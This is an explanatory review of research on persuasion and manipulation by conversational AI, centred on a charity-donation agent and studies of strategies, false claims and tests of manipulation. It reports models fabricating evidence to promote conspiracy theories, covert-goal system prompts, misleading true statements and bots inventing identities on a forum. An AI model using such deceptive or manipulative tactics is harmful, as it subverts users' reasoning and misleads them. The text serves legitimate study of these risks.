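# Persuasion and Manipulation by Conversational AI: Where the Line Lies and How to Hold It

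## What a persuasive agent is: the charity case

A persuasive agent is a conversational AI system whose goal is to change what a person believes or does. That person is the persuadee, and the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its goal is the operator. Some goals are prosocial, meaning that success should benefit the persuadee, other people or both, and not mainly the operator. Examples include getting someone to give to charity, take a vaccine or stop smoking.

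A useful example of a persuasive agent is one that chats with someone who has just earned a little money for an online task and asks them to give part of it to Save the Children, an international children's charity. Wang, Shi and colleagues first gave this task to human persuaders in *Persuasion for Good* (2019). *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) describes a system that does the persuading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that an AI increased donations to the same charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. The sums are tiny and hardly anyone objects to the cause, so if a message looks wrong here, the problem is probably the message itself.

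### Persuasion, manipulation and the words around them

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, and it can be good or bad. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. An agent does this when it tells someone what share of donations reaches children's programmes and where to check the figure. Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, as an operator would if it withheld people's pay until they donated.

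Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and that people generally presume to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives everyday examples such as making someone feel guilty, exaggerating the advantages of one option, nagging, and charming a person into wanting to please. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common, and about whether everything between coercion and rational persuasion counts as manipulation. One contested case is the nudge, which changes how a choice looks without removing options or greatly changing the money or effort they require, for instance by listing the largest donation first.

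Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) both treat it as a special case of manipulation. However, El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" as an umbrella term that includes manipulation, while Susser and colleagues reserve it for rational influence and contrast it with manipulation. This is mostly a difference of labels, but it can confuse readers, because "persuasive AI" is a compliment in the narrower sense, while the umbrella sense leaves open whether the AI manipulates. The umbrella sense fits the experiments better because they measure how much people were influenced, whether by facts or by guilt trips.

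Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. So it makes more sense to judge each message than to label the whole agent rational or manipulative.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is the damage done by what the person then believes or does. A guilt trip that raises no money still does process harm. If it persuades someone to donate money they needed, it also does outcome harm.

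### How such agents work and how researchers measure them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write a plausible reply to almost anything. Before a conversation starts, the operator gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the user usually can't see. These instructions can completely change an agent's character. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal in two versions of an experiment. One system prompt told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and the other left the tactics out and told it not to deceive. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its replies and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the score is the amount of money raised, training favours whatever replies raise more money.

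To find out whether a persuasive conversation changed anything, researchers need a randomly assigned control group that doesn't have the conversation and so shows what would have happened anyway. They often report the difference between the groups in percentage points. If 40% of the control group donates and 54% of the group that had the conversation does, the effect is 14 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 35%.

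They also have to decide whether to measure attitudes, which are what people think or say they favour, or behaviour, which is what people do. Asking persuadees to rate Save the Children out of 100 measures an attitude, while letting them donate their own pay measures a behaviour. The 2019 study shows that the two can differ widely.

### The PersuasionForGood study

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,285 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and over two months collected 1,017 typed dialogues in a dataset they called PersuasionForGood. Participants first filled in questionnaires on personality, moral views, values and decision-making style. The researchers then assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee at random, so that persuaders could not pick people who suited their style. Persuaders received tips on persuasion strategies with sample sentences. Persuadees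 knew only that they would talk about a specific charity. Each participant had to complete at least ten turns. Afterwards, both privately entered how much of their task payment they wanted to give.

Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something, compared with 424 (42%) of the persuaders. The 54% doesn't measure the effect of persuasion, because there was no control group and some persuadees would surely have given if a form had asked them. The share of people who gave is still a safer figure to use than the average donation, which Wang and colleagues report as $0.35 and Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, report as $2.17 for the same 1,017 dialogues.

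Among the persuadees who agreed in the chat to donate, 88 gave nothing when they filled in the private box, and 22 gave less than they had said. Wang and colleagues put these at 43% and 11% of a group of 236 people, but the percentages fit a base of about 205. On either base, more than a third of those who agreed gave nothing. An operator who counted agreements in the transcript would badly overestimate how many people its agent had persuaded to give.

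Four research assistants labelled 300 of the dialogues sentence by sentence, after practising until their labels agreed well. They sorted the persuaders' tactics into ten strategies. Seven are appeals, which try to change the persuadee's mind directly. The other three are inquiries, which are questions that build rapport and help the persuader tailor later appeals to the persuadee.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example, shortened | Sentences |
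|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Argues from reasons and evidence | A donation could help many young children | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tells a moving story, or stirs empathy, anger or guilt | This should make you mad | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | Points to the charity's record and sources | The charity is highly rated | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request, then asks for more | Even a small amount is a lot | 134 |
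| Self-modelling | Announces a gift of their own as an example | I will match your donation | 150 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or being helped | My brother and I gave to charity in place of birthday gifts | 91 |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate | It comes out of your task payment | 362 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | Have you heard of Save the Children? | 167 |
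| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the persuadee's opinion or interest | What do you think of the charity? | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's life and past giving | Do you have kids? | 151 |

Another 1,737 sentences, such as greetings and thanks, contained no strategy. The request for money is also missing from the list. It came up in every conversation, so it could not help explain who gave.

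### Which strategies went with donations

Wang and colleagues tested the ten strategies on 252 persuadees using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of a yes-or-no result. Only donation information had a statistically significant link with giving. Its coefficient was 0.31, so each step up in the measure multiplied the odds of a donation by about 1.36. Explaining how to give may well make giving easier, but the researchers point out that people who already meant to donate would be the ones to ask how, in which case the decision would have led to the explanation.

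The persuadee's traits were more clearly linked to donating. Older people gave more often, as did people who scored higher on agreeableness, caring about harm to others, benevolence and rational decision-making. The study also looked for strategies that suited particular people. Emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extroverts, as were personal questions among people who scored high on neuroticism. Asking agreeable people whether they knew the charity was associated with fewer donations. These pairings are weak evidence, because the personality and decision-style analyses alone involve 70 combinations of trait and strategy, and a 5% significance threshold would produce three or four significant results by chance. Wang and colleagues also warn against reading much into them.

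The ten labels group guilt with empathy, anger and storytelling under emotion appeal, so the 2019 analysis could not isolate guilt. Petrova and colleagues used three language models to label all 10,600 persuader turns in the dataset with a finer set of 41 strategies. An expert who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 84. Persuadees donated in 32.7% of the dialogues where the main model found an attempt to induce guilt, compared with 56.0% of the rest. The gap was about 23 points with each of the three models, even though they often disagreed about which turns used guilt. Persuadees donated more often when the persuader offered an exchange, such as matching a gift (72.2% against 52.2%), though this result was less consistent across the models.

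Guilt may backfire, but persuaders may also turn to it when they sense a refusal coming. The timing suggests that some did: only 15.6% of persuadees gave when guilt first came late in the conversation, compared with 45.9% when it came early, and the early rate is not reliably different from the rate in dialogues without guilt. The broad categories of strategy a persuader used explained very little about who gave. They had a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall donation rate. Adding how positive and how interested the persuadee sounded raised it to only 0.08. Because nobody assigned the strategies at random, a builder can't use these figures to work out what an agent would gain or lose by changing tactics.

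### What the researchers said about ethics, and two lines that test it

Wang and colleagues wrote that persuasion can do good or harm, and borrowed the Roman rhetorician Quintilian's ideal of "a good man speaking well". They argued that the intention to benefit the person being persuaded has to come before building persuasive skill. They also said that people should know they are talking to a machine and be able to reach the humans behind it. Developers, in their view, should explain why they collect personal data, get active consent, and keep monitoring conversations for inappropriate or discriminatory replies.

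These rules are sensible, but the charity task fits them awkwardly because a donation benefits children somewhere else and leaves the persuadee with less money. Either "benefit" has to include benefit to other people, or the field's founding example violates the field's first principle. The rules also give little guidance on individual sentences, where most of the difficulty lies.

In the paper's sample dialogue, the persuadee offers to match whatever the persuader gives. The persuader answers that if the persuadee gives the full $0.30, "i will have no moral right to donate less", and they settle on $0.30 each. The persuadee had left the amount up to the persuader. The reply returns the choice to the persuadee, suggests the maximum, and makes the persuader's own gift depend on the answer, so a smaller donation would now mean less for the charity from both of them. The annotators labelled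 the line as self-modelling, and on a friendly reading it is just a pledge that binds the speaker. It contains no lie or threat, but it also gives no new reason to think the charity deserves the money.

*Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, whose system draws on the 300 annotated dialogues, gives "I'll match your donation, and together we can double the amount!" as an example of a persuasive appeal in the data. A human worker with a payment to spend can make this offer sincerely, but a language model has no payment, so the same offer from a model is deceptive unless the operator puts up the money.

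*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reproduces a dialogue with a less obvious problem. The persuader asks whether the persuadee believes that children in need deserve help. Later, when asking for the payment, the persuader adds: "You said earlier you believe children in need deserve help from others." Reminding people of their own values can be a good argument, but almost nobody would answer no to that question, and the persuader seems to ask it mainly to quote the answer back.

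### The decisions a builder faces

How much such an agent can move people, and whether it needs true claims to do so, are questions of fact, and the answers set the stakes for everything else. After that, a builder of the charity agent has to decide:

1. Which test of manipulation to apply. Without one there is no principled way to classify the "no moral right" line.
2. Whether the agent may persuade at all, given who the operator is, who gains and who is on the other end.
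3. Which strategies it may use, and whether guilt, small first requests or quoted-back answers are among them.
4. What it must disclose: that it is a machine, and that it is there to get a donation.
5. How far it may tailor its appeals, for example by picking emotional stories for people whose answers suggest they are extroverts.
6. How to train it so that a reward for donations does not teach it to manipulate.
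7. How to evaluate it before release, when manipulative wording and actual influence are different things to measure.
8. What to monitor once it is talking to the public, and which laws apply.

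## How strongly AI conversation persuades, and whether accuracy matters

Until recently, research suggested that language models persuade about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between models and humans of 0.02 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. But the results varied widely between studies. Nine of the twelve comparisons used models that were already old (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4), and seven had participants read a single message instead of having a conversation.

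Two large studies from late 2025 tested persuasion through conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a British experiment in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 different models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the other study, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in which 2,306 US citizens talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already liked its candidate and had a bigger effect on people who didn't. Experiments around elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results.

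Both studies show that AI conversation can change minds, but they don't show how it compares with a skilled human persuader.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison in four preregistered experiments, publicly committing to the design and main analyses before collecting data. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

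In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat, and rated their agreement again. The platform randomly matched them with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that talked about something non-political. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, instructed to persuade by providing information.

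To find people who could persuade better than the AI, the researchers ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited champion debaters, let them choose the policy issues and paid them to prepare. The best performers in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

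| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
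| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, larger than that of any human group, and no individual human did better than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead in the table compares the coached debaters only with the AI that competed in the same experiment. By the same comparison, the AI had led by 6.0 points before coaching.

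The setting may have favoured the AI. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so the humans couldn't use their voice, their presence or an existing relationship. The platform also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers. A doctor messaging a patient, or a salesperson meeting a customer in person, might do better than these humans did.

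### The donation experiment

In the fourth experiment, which used the charity case, each persuadee received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had done well in an earlier comparison of ways to get people to act.

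Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, hence the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4 pence either way.

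The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Those who gave also gave about 13 pence more, so much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. Even if an operator might be delighted with this, someone should read the conversations, especially when a person who was willing to give 50 pence ends up giving the whole pound, to find out whether a good reason or social pressure made the difference.

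The persuadees rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire, including building up from small commitments to larger ones, although the AI's instructions named only one strategy, giving facts about impact. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have given high marks for everything. But the model may instead have used techniques that nobody had asked for. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right, which is another reason to read the transcripts.

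Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the study overstates its donation result because the gifts were fractions of a pound. The objection is fair for any forecast about large or monthly donations, because people may treat a surprise £1 bonus very differently from money they had planned to spend. It matters less for the agent in this case, which asks for part of a small payment, as in the study.

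### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the persuadees again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

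The people in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their chat. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time.

How much this fading matters depends on the goal. If someone donates at the end of the chat, the charity keeps the money even if the donor later changes their mind. But people who quit smoking have to keep it up, and a vaccination may be weeks away, so an agent encouraging either has to have a lasting effect or talk to the person repeatedly. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or strengthen it.

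### Why the AI wins: the number of claims

Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply. The AI wrote about 294 words and replied in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version limited to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. The models didn't follow word limits precisely, so the researchers adjusted the target daily to bring the running average back to the debaters' level.

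When its replies were slowed and shortened, the AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. The ordinary AI beat this restricted version by 4.2 points. Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half turns, so the ordinary AI didn't win by keeping people talking longer.

The researchers think the number of factual claims explains this. An automated system identified the checkable claims in each conversation and searched the web to check them. The ordinary AI made about 37 per conversation and the constrained version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and the ordinary AI. Ratings from the people being persuaded also fit this explanation. The constraint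 lowered their ratings for strength of argument and for how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment by only 6 or 7.

This is good evidence, but the constraint changed length, speed and the number of claims together, and no condition changed the number of claims alone. The coached debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five afterwards, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Either humans persuade more with each claim, or something besides claims was helping them.

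*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) puts more weight on tone. It compared replies from three older models with human comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the other person, often with phrases like the one in the paper's title, while successful human comments rarely did. Crowd workers judged the models' replies more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases, but they were guessing how someone else would react. Hackenburg and colleagues measured actual changes of mind and found that human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Tone may well help, but the case that information persuades is stronger.

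Hackenburg and colleagues offer a few possible explanations for why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to this person, or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters a great deal for manipulation. Someone who weighs several good reasons, or finds the one that matters to them, is responding to reasons, while someone who gives in because there are so many is responding only to the number. In a 14-minute chat, 37 claims works out to one about every 23 seconds, including the time the person spends typing. Nobody can inspect that many at that speed, so much of the effect may not be rational persuasion.

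### False claims work too, and people don't notice them

In the same experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about equally strongly. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims alone. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Persuadees also didn't notice the inaccuracies. They rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the correlation between this rating and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. So an operator can't rely on complaints or satisfaction scores to find out whether its agent is misinforming people. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

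David Rand, an author of both 2025 studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." But a model pushed to make more claims also makes more false ones, and training for persuasiveness tends to make this worse. Telling a model to use facts doesn't fully prevent false claims. In the election experiments, the researchers told the chatbots to be fact-based, but those arguing for right-wing candidates still made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries, Nature Asia reports.

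A simple calculation shows how the errors add up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5% of an agent's claims are false and that the errors are independent of one another. The chance that a conversation contains no false claims is then 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each claim:

- With 37 claims, 0.95³⁷ ≈ 0.15, so about 15% of conversations are free of falsehood.
- With 12 claims, 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, so about 54% are.

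For long conversations to be error-free as often as short ones, the operator would have to cut the error rate from 5% to about 1.7%. In practice, errors probably cluster, because a model that is wrong about one charity programme is likely to be wrong about it repeatedly. More conversations would then be error-free than calculated, but the rest would each contain more errors on average. Even so, a 95% accuracy rate could still mean that most donors hear something false.

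### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The evidence linking accuracy to persuasion comes from comparing conversations that happened to differ in accuracy. A stronger test is to have the same model argue both for and against mostly false claims, then compare how persuasive it is on each side.

This line of research began in 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. Linch notes that the reduction was still there two months later. This raised the worry that the same method could also strengthen such beliefs.

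Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued either for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found that people who chat with an AI about an unrelated topic hardly change their beliefs.

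| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

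The researchers had explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence, except in the version with the accuracy instruction. Under those conditions, arguments against conspiracy theories were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for them. Standard GPT-4o promoted the theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and about as effectively. Large changes in belief were more common, though, when the model argued against the theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

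The last column of the table also suggests that lying more doesn't necessarily persuade more. Claude told about half as many lies as Gemini or Grok and was at least as persuasive. But this compares only three models, which differ in many other ways.

For a builder, the most useful result is the effect of the accuracy instruction. The researchers stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly changed how well it debunked them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of promotion conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory, often arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64% of standard GPT-4o's.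 The researchers did not preregister this experiment and compared it with earlier ones on different people. However, debunking worked about equally well in every group, which makes it less likely that these participants were simply harder to persuade.

This fits with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people don't filter out false claims. The instruction limited what the model could say but didn't make people better at spotting lies. That limit reduces persuasion most when the facts don't support the model's position. An agent raising money for a good charity can make plenty of true claims, so a similar instruction should have little effect on donations. If donations did fall sharply, the operator would learn that many of them had depended on false claims.

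An agent can still mislead with true statements, a practice called paltering. The most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations still raised belief in conspiracy theories, by about 11 points without the accuracy instruction and 5 points with it. The model could pick out suspicious facts, leave out context, or pair two true claims to imply a false one. A charity agent could do the same by mentioning how many millions of children the charity reached last year in the same sentence as a request for 30 cents. Even if the figure were accurate, the donor would get a false idea of what 30 cents can do, and a fact-checker that looks at one claim at a time would miss the problem.

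GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, mostly refused to promote the theories, even with permission to lie. In 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build resistance into a model, but the other three models show that operators shouldn't assume it is there.

### Corrections, and what people pass on

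After the conversation, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a warning that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19 points, to nearly 6 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the idea, then fell to 10% after the correction.

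These reversals are impressive, but the corrections were made under ideal conditions. They came immediately, addressed exactly what the person had heard, and couldn't be skipped. In ordinary use, someone who hears a false claim about a charity closes the chat without seeing a correction. An operator that keeps transcripts could send one afterwards, but these experiments don't show whether a late correction would work as well.

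Costello and colleagues also asked people in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a clearly larger effect than arguing for the theory. It cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. When arguing for the theory, Claude and Grok raised that share by less than 9 points, which could have been chance, and Gemini had no detectable effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. The posts were hypothetical, though, so the experiment didn't measure what people actually share. A donor's private gift has no audience, so this caution may not protect donors.

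### Does any of this happen outside experiments?

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion works in elections or on social media. It argues that experiments make persuasion easy because participants agree in advance to a long conversation and give it their attention. Outside experiments, persuaders must first get someone to listen. During the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of them replied.

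Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But advertisements aren't conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The reply rate is stronger evidence because it concerns the kind of text conversation that the experiments tested.

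The charity case shows how much the reply rate matters. Suppose the AI's 21.3-pence effect applied to everyone who chatted with it. If 1,000 people chatted with it at the end of a paid task, the AI would raise about £213 more than a neutral conversation would. If the operator texted 1,000 strangers and 1.7% replied, the AI would raise about £3.60 more. The strangers also wouldn't have a free £1 to give away.

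Cost estimates also suggest a modest advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Zhongren Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It concludes that the difficulty of getting many people to talk to a chatbot limited the threat at the time. Distrust can also make AI less persuasive. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was worse at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased.

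Linch describes a study outside the laboratory in which Zurich researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum ChangeMyView. The accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. Some invented identities, including a trauma counsellor. The study was arguably unethical, and it provides little evidence about persuading strangers who don't want to talk, because people go to that forum to have their views challenged. Still, the users were not paid to pay attention. Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects in the world, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and winning attention.

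The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that reaching people may matter more than persuading them, and that their 14-minute conversations would be hard to reproduce without paying participants. The sceptics mostly accept the experimental results. The remaining uncertainty is how often an operator can get a willing person into a long conversation.

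Many of these agents talk with people who have already chosen to talk, such as someone who opens a clinic's app to ask about a vaccine or signs up with a service to stop smoking. The charity agent meets people who have just finished a paid task and have money to allocate, conditions very close to those of the donation experiment. Its builder should take the laboratory effects seriously, even if the same agent would achieve almost nothing by texting strangers.

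## Choosing a test for manipulation

An agent that raises three times as much money as professional canvassers may be giving people better reasons or putting more pressure on them. Its builder needs a test of manipulation to tell which. Plenty of harmless influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, so the test can't count everything between the two as manipulation. People who dress up for a job interview are neither giving reasons nor making threats, as Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) points out, and hardly anyone would accuse them of manipulating the interviewer.

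Philosophers have tried to draw the line more exactly. Robert Noggle, who defends one of the resulting accounts, surveys them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. None of the accounts has won general agreement, and each is hard to apply to at least one familiar tactic.

### Bypassing reason and hidden influence

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is subliminal advertising. If a message that flashed by too fast to notice could make people buy a Coke, it would change what they did without their thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work this well, and the example sets a very high bar for what counts as manipulation. Guilt trips, flattery and nagging wouldn't count, because they all leave people able to think about what they're doing.

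Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body may influence smokers without telling them anything new, and an appeal to the Golden Rule invites people to imagine how something would feel. Few people would call either one manipulation. Philosophers could treat emotion as part of reason, but they would then have to say which emotional appeals are acceptable, and that is close to the question they started with.

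*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. People aren't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. One of the paper's cases is Uber, whose app would tell drivers who were trying to log off something like "you're $10 away from making $330!" The figure could be accurate, but the message exploits people's preoccupation with goals, even arbitrary ones, to keep them driving. The definition therefore explains how someone can manipulate people without telling them anything false.

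This definition is popular in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,035 people in which some chatbots had hidden incentives. Some of those incentives were prosocial, so a chatbot could count as manipulative even when it steered someone towards something good for them.

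But a lot of manipulation happens in the open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and people usually know when someone is guilt-tripping them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies. Buyers may know what the smell is for and still find the house more appealing.

Defenders can reply that manipulators hide their intentions, even when the influence is obvious. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that they could plausibly deny what they are doing. This fits a salesperson who poses as an impartial adviser, but not the teenager, who is open about wanting a phone.

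Klenk also objects on moral grounds that this definition puts the burden on the victims. If influence stops being manipulation once people can see it, the obvious remedy is to teach people to spot it. An operator could also abuse the definition by having its charity agent announce that it is about to make people feel guilty, then carry on as before.

### Failing to track reasons

Other philosophers agree that manipulation works against reason but deny that it has to bypass reason. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Jason Hanna describes at least some types of manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that make someone's deliberation worse. For Massimo Renzo, manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. The person may do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason.

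A charity agent can get people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose a person has good reason to donate because children need help, but the agent gets the money by making the person afraid of looking mean. The donation helps the children, but on Renzo's account this would still be manipulation, because the children's need isn't why the person gave.

These accounts also make better sense of the smoking picture. If the picture leads smokers to take a real danger as seriously as they should, it improves their response to reasons, even though it appeals to their feelings.

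The difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that there are many kinds of reason. Someone who needs their money for the bus home has a prudential reason to keep it and a moral reason to give it away. A moving appeal could make the moral reason clearer while making them forget that they need the bus fare. An AI developer might settle for the person's own view of what matters, and ask what they would decide with all the relevant facts in mind. This doesn't resolve the philosophical dispute, but the person being persuaded can help answer the question.

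### Trickery and mistakes

Trickery accounts of manipulation broaden the idea of deception. A liar gives someone a false belief. Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator may also give them a desire or emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or draw their attention to something that hardly matters to the choice. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who ruins Othello with unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions as well as false beliefs. Claudia Mills argues that manipulators knowingly disguise bad reasons as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the faults manipulators induce typically work against the person's own interests.

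On this approach, a guilt trip is manipulative when the guilt is inappropriate or excessive. Someone who promised to donate and then kept the money may have reason to feel guilty, but someone who has just finished a paid task and hadn't thought about charity probably doesn't.

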